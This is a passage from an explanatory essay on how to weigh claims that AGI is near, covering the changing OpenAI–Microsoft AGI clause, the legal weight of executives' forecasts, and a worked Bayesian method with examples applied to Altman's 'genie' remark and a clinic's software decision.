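In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This arrangement lasted six months. Under new terms announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described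 another revision in July, but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April.

Under the published terms, no payment depends on whether AGI exists, so nobody decides whether it does. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Altman had also used the word "spiritual" to back away from his statement to Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI.

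Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term. If Brockman had welcomed everyone to the AGI era in March, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he meant it, and the panel might have had to meet. By September he could say it without either consequence. The timing doesn't prove that the contract had been holding OpenAI back, since the company also had a new, stronger model to talk about.

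A different contract may contain a better test. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire, a technology news site, found in regulatory filings that Amazon must pay $35 billion of that later if OpenAI goes public or reaches a certain milestone. The milestone is blacked out in the public version of the contract, and some journalists guessed that it was AGI. Altman said that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That doesn't quite rule out AGI as the milestone, because reaching it would trigger a payment, not stop the deal.

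Whatever the milestone is, lawyers on both sides presumably defined it precisely enough to make Amazon pay within five business days. Outsiders would probably learn more from that definition than from podcasts.

### Forecasts that nobody can sue over

Most public forecasts about AI carry no legal consequence. "We are in the singularity" doesn't describe a product, and "close" sets no deadline. Musk and Tesla paid a total of $40 million over his claim of "funding secured," but he loses only some credibility for wrongly predicting that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

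Letting people sue over every failed forecast would also do harm. Careful executives would stop making forecasts, as Congress feared in 1995, and the public would lose warnings as well as hype, including Amodei's warning about the internet. Judges would also have to decide what counts as AGI, a question OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle for years before giving up.

A company can still choose to make a binding promise. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball, caught influenza and claimed the £100. The company argued that the advertisement was mere puffery, but the judges cited its statement about the £1,000 and made it pay. Altman could make the same kind of offer about the genie by listing the wishes it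 will grant, setting a date and depositing money to pay claims if it fails.

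## How can the evidence be weighed together?

Altman hasn't put money behind the genie, so anyone who wants to know how likely it is has to combine weaker evidence, such as old forecasts, test results, surveys and the behaviour of people with something to sell. A reader can do this in five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that a named observation by a named date would show it true or false.
2. Choose a starting probability from past cases and current trends, before counting anything the speaker said.
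3. For each piece of evidence, estimate how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, then adjust the probability.
4. Check whether several pieces of evidence come from one source.
5. Write down what would change the answer, and by how much.

People who skip the first step can end up arguing about different claims. *奥特曼惊人预言* (2026), a report published by the Chinese video-game site 3DM, quoted the genie remark and then explained that it was only a metaphor for very intelligent AI, which wouldn't grant every wish. A reader who takes it that way might call the claim likely, while one who takes "any" literally would call it absurd, even though the two may agree about AI.

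### Bayes' rule

The third step uses Bayes' rule, which the English clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in the eighteenth century. Call the claim H and the evidence E. P(H) is the starting probability, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. There are two ways to calculate the chance that the claim is true and the evidence also appears, and they have to agree:

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

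The same is true of the chance that the claim is false and the evidence appears anyway:

P(E) × P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E), which is often hard to estimate:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x).

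In an example with invented numbers, a reader gives a 10% probability to the claim that a company will have a certain product within two years. The chief executive then says the product is close. The reader thinks he would say this 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Her odds rise from 0.11 to 0.17, which raises the probability to 14%.

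Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. Chief executives announce 90 of the true ones and 540 of the false ones, so 90 of the 630 announcements, or 14%, are true.

The company then does something costly, such as promising customers a large refund if the product is late. The reader thinks it would do this 50% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 5, so her probability rises from 14% to 45%. The refund offer raises her estimate much more than the interview did, even though the company was less likely to make the offer than to give the interview.

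### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the statement and the offer are independent, meaning that once she knows whether the claim is true, learning about one wouldn't help her predict the other. Often they aren't independent. For example, one encouraging internal test might prompt both the company's offer and its chief executive's statement, and if that test was misleading, both pieces of evidence are too.

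| If the company makes the offer, how often does its chief executive also say the product is close? | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time if the claim is true, 60% if it is false (independent) | 7.5 | 45% |
| 95% if true, 80% if false | 5.9 | 40% |
| Always | 5 | 36% |

The statement in the last row adds nothing, because anyone who knew about the offer could have predicted it. The offer might also be weaker evidence than it looks. If it wins so many customers that the company would make it 40% of the time even when the claim was false, its ratio drops to 1.25, and the offer alone raises the claim's probability from 10% to only 12%.

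Repetition can mislead people even more. If the chief executive says the same thing in ten interviews, a reader who counts each interview as new evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times and ends up at about 86%, when she should have stayed near 14%.

Evidence about AI has a lot of hidden repetition. Costa found that most of the measurements in his audit came from METR. Although his data came from 16 sources, he calculated that it was as concentrated as data split evenly among 1.85 sources.

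On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration.

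Someone who cites METR's time horizons, METR's estimate for Anthropic and this forecast as three reasons to expect fast progress is mostly counting METR's judgement three times. The forecasters add analysis of their own, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and their conclusion can't be more certain than that. One way to check for this problem is to ask which evidence would still hold if METR had made a mistake. The mathematical proofs and the companies' revenue would.

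Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier forecasts as a robust signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They give any specific date a low rating. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The agreement between methods is therefore probably weaker evidence than it appears.

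### Where to start

The starting probability can matter more than anything the company does. If the statement and the refund offer are independent, together they move a reader who starts at 5% to 28%, and one who starts at 30% to 76%. For claims about AI, the two obvious sources for a starting probability give very different figures.

One piece of evidence is the long record of missed dates. People have been promising a machine that can do any human work since Herbert Simon in 1965, and every such promise whose date has arrived has failed. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2), so 20 failed promises would give the next one a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5%. The record is useful because it reflects obstacles that nobody foresaw. But an invention that eventually works also has an unbroken run of failures before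 it succeeds. Laplace's rule also treats every attempt as alike, although Simon had nothing resembling today's models.

The other is the steep trend since 2024. Decent evidence supports trusting trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated AI's hacking scores in 2025 partly because some of them relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend.

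*Hurtling through 2026* describes a forecaster's minimum prediction for the year, which was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, AI models won gold medals but all failed the last problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores.

Trends can also mislead. In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000. Progress in both cases required building plants and finding customers for them. A trend in test scores is therefore a good starting point for judging claims about software, but the record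 of missed dates deserves more weight when a claim also depends on construction, regulators or every occupation at once.

The tournament also helps to show how much recent forecasting errors should change people's views. It included four questions about how AI would perform on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

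The two groups' views can be treated as rival theories of AI progress. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability the experts gave it divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it. The four ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, and multiplying them gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' faster view. But the results aren't independent, since the same improvement in models could raise all four scores. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1, which would move someone who had thought the two views equally likely from 50% to about 75% on the faster one. Both groups underestimated progress, so it may be faster than even the experts' view implies.

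Because the starting points are so far apart, it's better to carry both through the calculation than to average them early. Comparing the results shows the reader whether the choice of starting point matters and whether it explains the disagreement.

### The three readings of the genie

The genie remark adds little to any of the three readings. Altman's dated forecasts are sometimes right. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that year's results in mathematics supported him. But he had strong reasons to talk up a genie in July whether or not one was close, so a ratio of 1.5 seems high. The ranges below depend on other evidence, and their inputs are judgements that readers can replace with their own.

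The weak reading requires a product that does 80% of day-long information and computer jobs by July 2028. About half of the one-year predictions in the State of AI Report came fully true, so 40% to 60% is a reasonable starting probability for a specific, fairly near-term claim. The most informative evidence is how fast success rates on real work are rising. OpenAI's agents completed 13% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in March and 35% in October, so the odds of success grew 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the success rate would pass 80% around September 2027. The top score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, and extrapolating its odds in the same way gives 80% around June 2027.

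Both dates are well before the deadline. But AI companies reported both latest figures, the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed, and the last failures may be the hardest to fix, especially where a job depends on looking at pictures. If rises like these are three times as likely in a world where the weak reading comes true as in one where it doesn't, the range becomes roughly 65% to 80%.

The middle reading requires AI to complete a month of a remote employee's work with a success rate of 95% overall and at least 90% in every occupation. Forecasts by LEAP's experts implied a probability of only a few per cent by July 2028. If time horizons keep growing at their current pace, they would reach a month more than six months too late, which might justify 15%. The strongest new evidence is the apparent acceleration at Anthropic, but it deserves a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5, because it comes from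 the same organisation as the time horizons and because faster research inside a laboratory doesn't guarantee a reliable product for every occupation. Applying that ratio to both estimates gives a probability of about 5% to 20%.

Multiplying probabilities gives a similar estimate. Someone might see a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and, if that happens, a 30% chance that a cheap, reliable product for all remote jobs is on public sale by the following July. They should then give the middle reading 18%, plus a little for other ways it could come true. Someone who puts the first chance at 15% gets about 5%. The 30% is the figure most open to dispute. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Company leaders' recent predictions have also taken up to three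 times as long as they said, so a genie that Altman expected in two years could easily take six.

The strong reading requires 300 successes out of 300 on wishes that sceptics wrote. To have even odds of passing, a system could fail no more than about one wish in 430. Some permitted wishes can't come true by July 2031 however clever the system is, such as proving that a new vaccine protects people for ten years. If just 1% of the pool were like that, a system that was perfect at everything else would pass only about 5% of the time. So the most important evidence is about how long things take in the physical world, and the probability is below 1% from either starting point. Altman himself didn't sound sure of the timing in December, when, Sanders reports, he found it hard to guess what models much smarter than people could do, or whether it would take them a century or a millennium.

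| Reading | Start | After weighing the evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, by July 2028 | 40% to 60% | 65% to 80% | Professionals compare about 400 day-long jobs by people and AI without knowing which is which |
| Middle, by July 2028 | 3% to 15% | 5% to 20% | An independent body tests month-long jobs in the occupations where AI seems worst |
| Strong, by July 2031 | Below 1% | Below 1% | One wish that the system fails to grant |

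The middle reading would take a lot of testing to confirm but could take fairly little to refute, because it requires AI to reach 90% in every occupation. If AI can do only 80% of the jobs in one occupation, a test of about 100 jobs would usually be enough to show that it falls short.

These ranges may still be too narrow. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between them. If one careful person's range leaves out half the variance, it should be about 1.4 times as wide.

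### Deciding in advance what would change your mind

If one result would raise a reader's probability for a claim, the opposite result must lower it. Suppose a reader gives the weak reading a 75% probability. She estimates that the chance of no public agent passing 65% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027 is 10% if the weak reading is true and 50% if it is false. If no agent passes by then, her probability would fall to about 38%, and if one does, it would rise to 84%. Writing these estimates down now makes it harder for her to decide later that the index never mattered.

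The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does something like this in public. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

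The group has changed its method as well as its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend. They look at how long the gain in speed takes to double, counting it as 0.5 if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast.

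The forecasters' willingness to revise their dates in both directions is a good sign, but the size of the revisions is a reason for caution. Their dates moved back by about three years and then forward again by a similar amount in roughly a year, although the milestones weren't identical. A reader should put a wide range around their next published date.

Governments find it harder than individual readers to commit themselves in advance, because people argue about what each AI milestone means when it happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make planners rethink slow forecasts, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

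### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

Whether to believe a claim and whether to prepare for it are different questions. Suppose preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the claim came true. If the claim has probability p, doing nothing loses pL on average, so preparing pays when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

In an example with invented figures, the clinic that wants a booking system is about to sign a five-year software contract, and the supplier will add an early exit clause for $1,500. Without the clause, the clinic will waste $40,000 on software it no longer needs if an assistant that meets the middle reading goes on sale by July 2028. The clause is worth buying if the chance of that is above 1,500/40,000, or 3.75%. The whole range of 5% to 20% is above this threshold, so the clinic doesn't need a more exact estimate to decide. It should pay for the clause,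 even though it will probably never use it for this reason.

The same belief doesn't justify every decision. Suppose a receptionist is leaving, and the clinic considers keeping the post empty in case AI can soon do the job. That would cost $30,000 in missed appointments and save perhaps $40,000 if the assistant arrived. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 75%. The clinic's estimate is lower, so it should hire someone.

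If the exit clause would recover only half of the loss, its threshold doubles to 7.5%, which is inside the range. Studying the evidence more closely is worth the clinic's time only in that case.

Critics object that this reasoning can justify reacting to every alarm, since anyone can make the probability threshold tiny by describing a big enough disaster. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, spending $1 billion to prevent it is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 100,000, which nobody can tell apart from 1 in 10 million. When researchers asked people about human extinction, the median answer changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the format of the question. Sarma and colleagues accept that, taken to extremes, the argument could support almost any amount of precautionary spending.

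By this formula, most alarms about ordinary losses aren't worth acting on. If the clinic paid $1,500 to guard against each of twenty alarms, and each had a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss, it would spend $30,000 to avoid an average loss of $8,000. People who use the formula to justify guarding against enormous losses often leave out some of the drawbacks. Badly designed AI rules can protect big companies from start-ups, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Money spent on preventing one disaster also isn't available for another, so planners should compare how much harm each extra dollar prevents. When the loss is immense and the probability is little more than a guess, multiplying the two gives an unreliable answer, so it makes sense to prefer measures that would be worth having anyway.

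Sarma and colleagues recommend measures of that kind, such as government staff who understand AI and can test it, because they would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. In the formula, a benefit B that comes either way reduces the threshold to (C − B)/L. If the clinic thinks the exit clause is worth $1,000 for other reasons, such as being able to leave a supplier that stops answering the phone, it should buy the clause at any probability above 1.25%.

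Waiting for better evidence is often sensible, but only if there will be time to act on it. Governments can watch wages and employment before deciding how much help to give workers, but Sarma and colleagues point out that expanding unemployment insurance and building retraining programmes takes years of legislation and administration. A government that starts only when job losses appear will not have these programmes ready for the people who lost their jobs.
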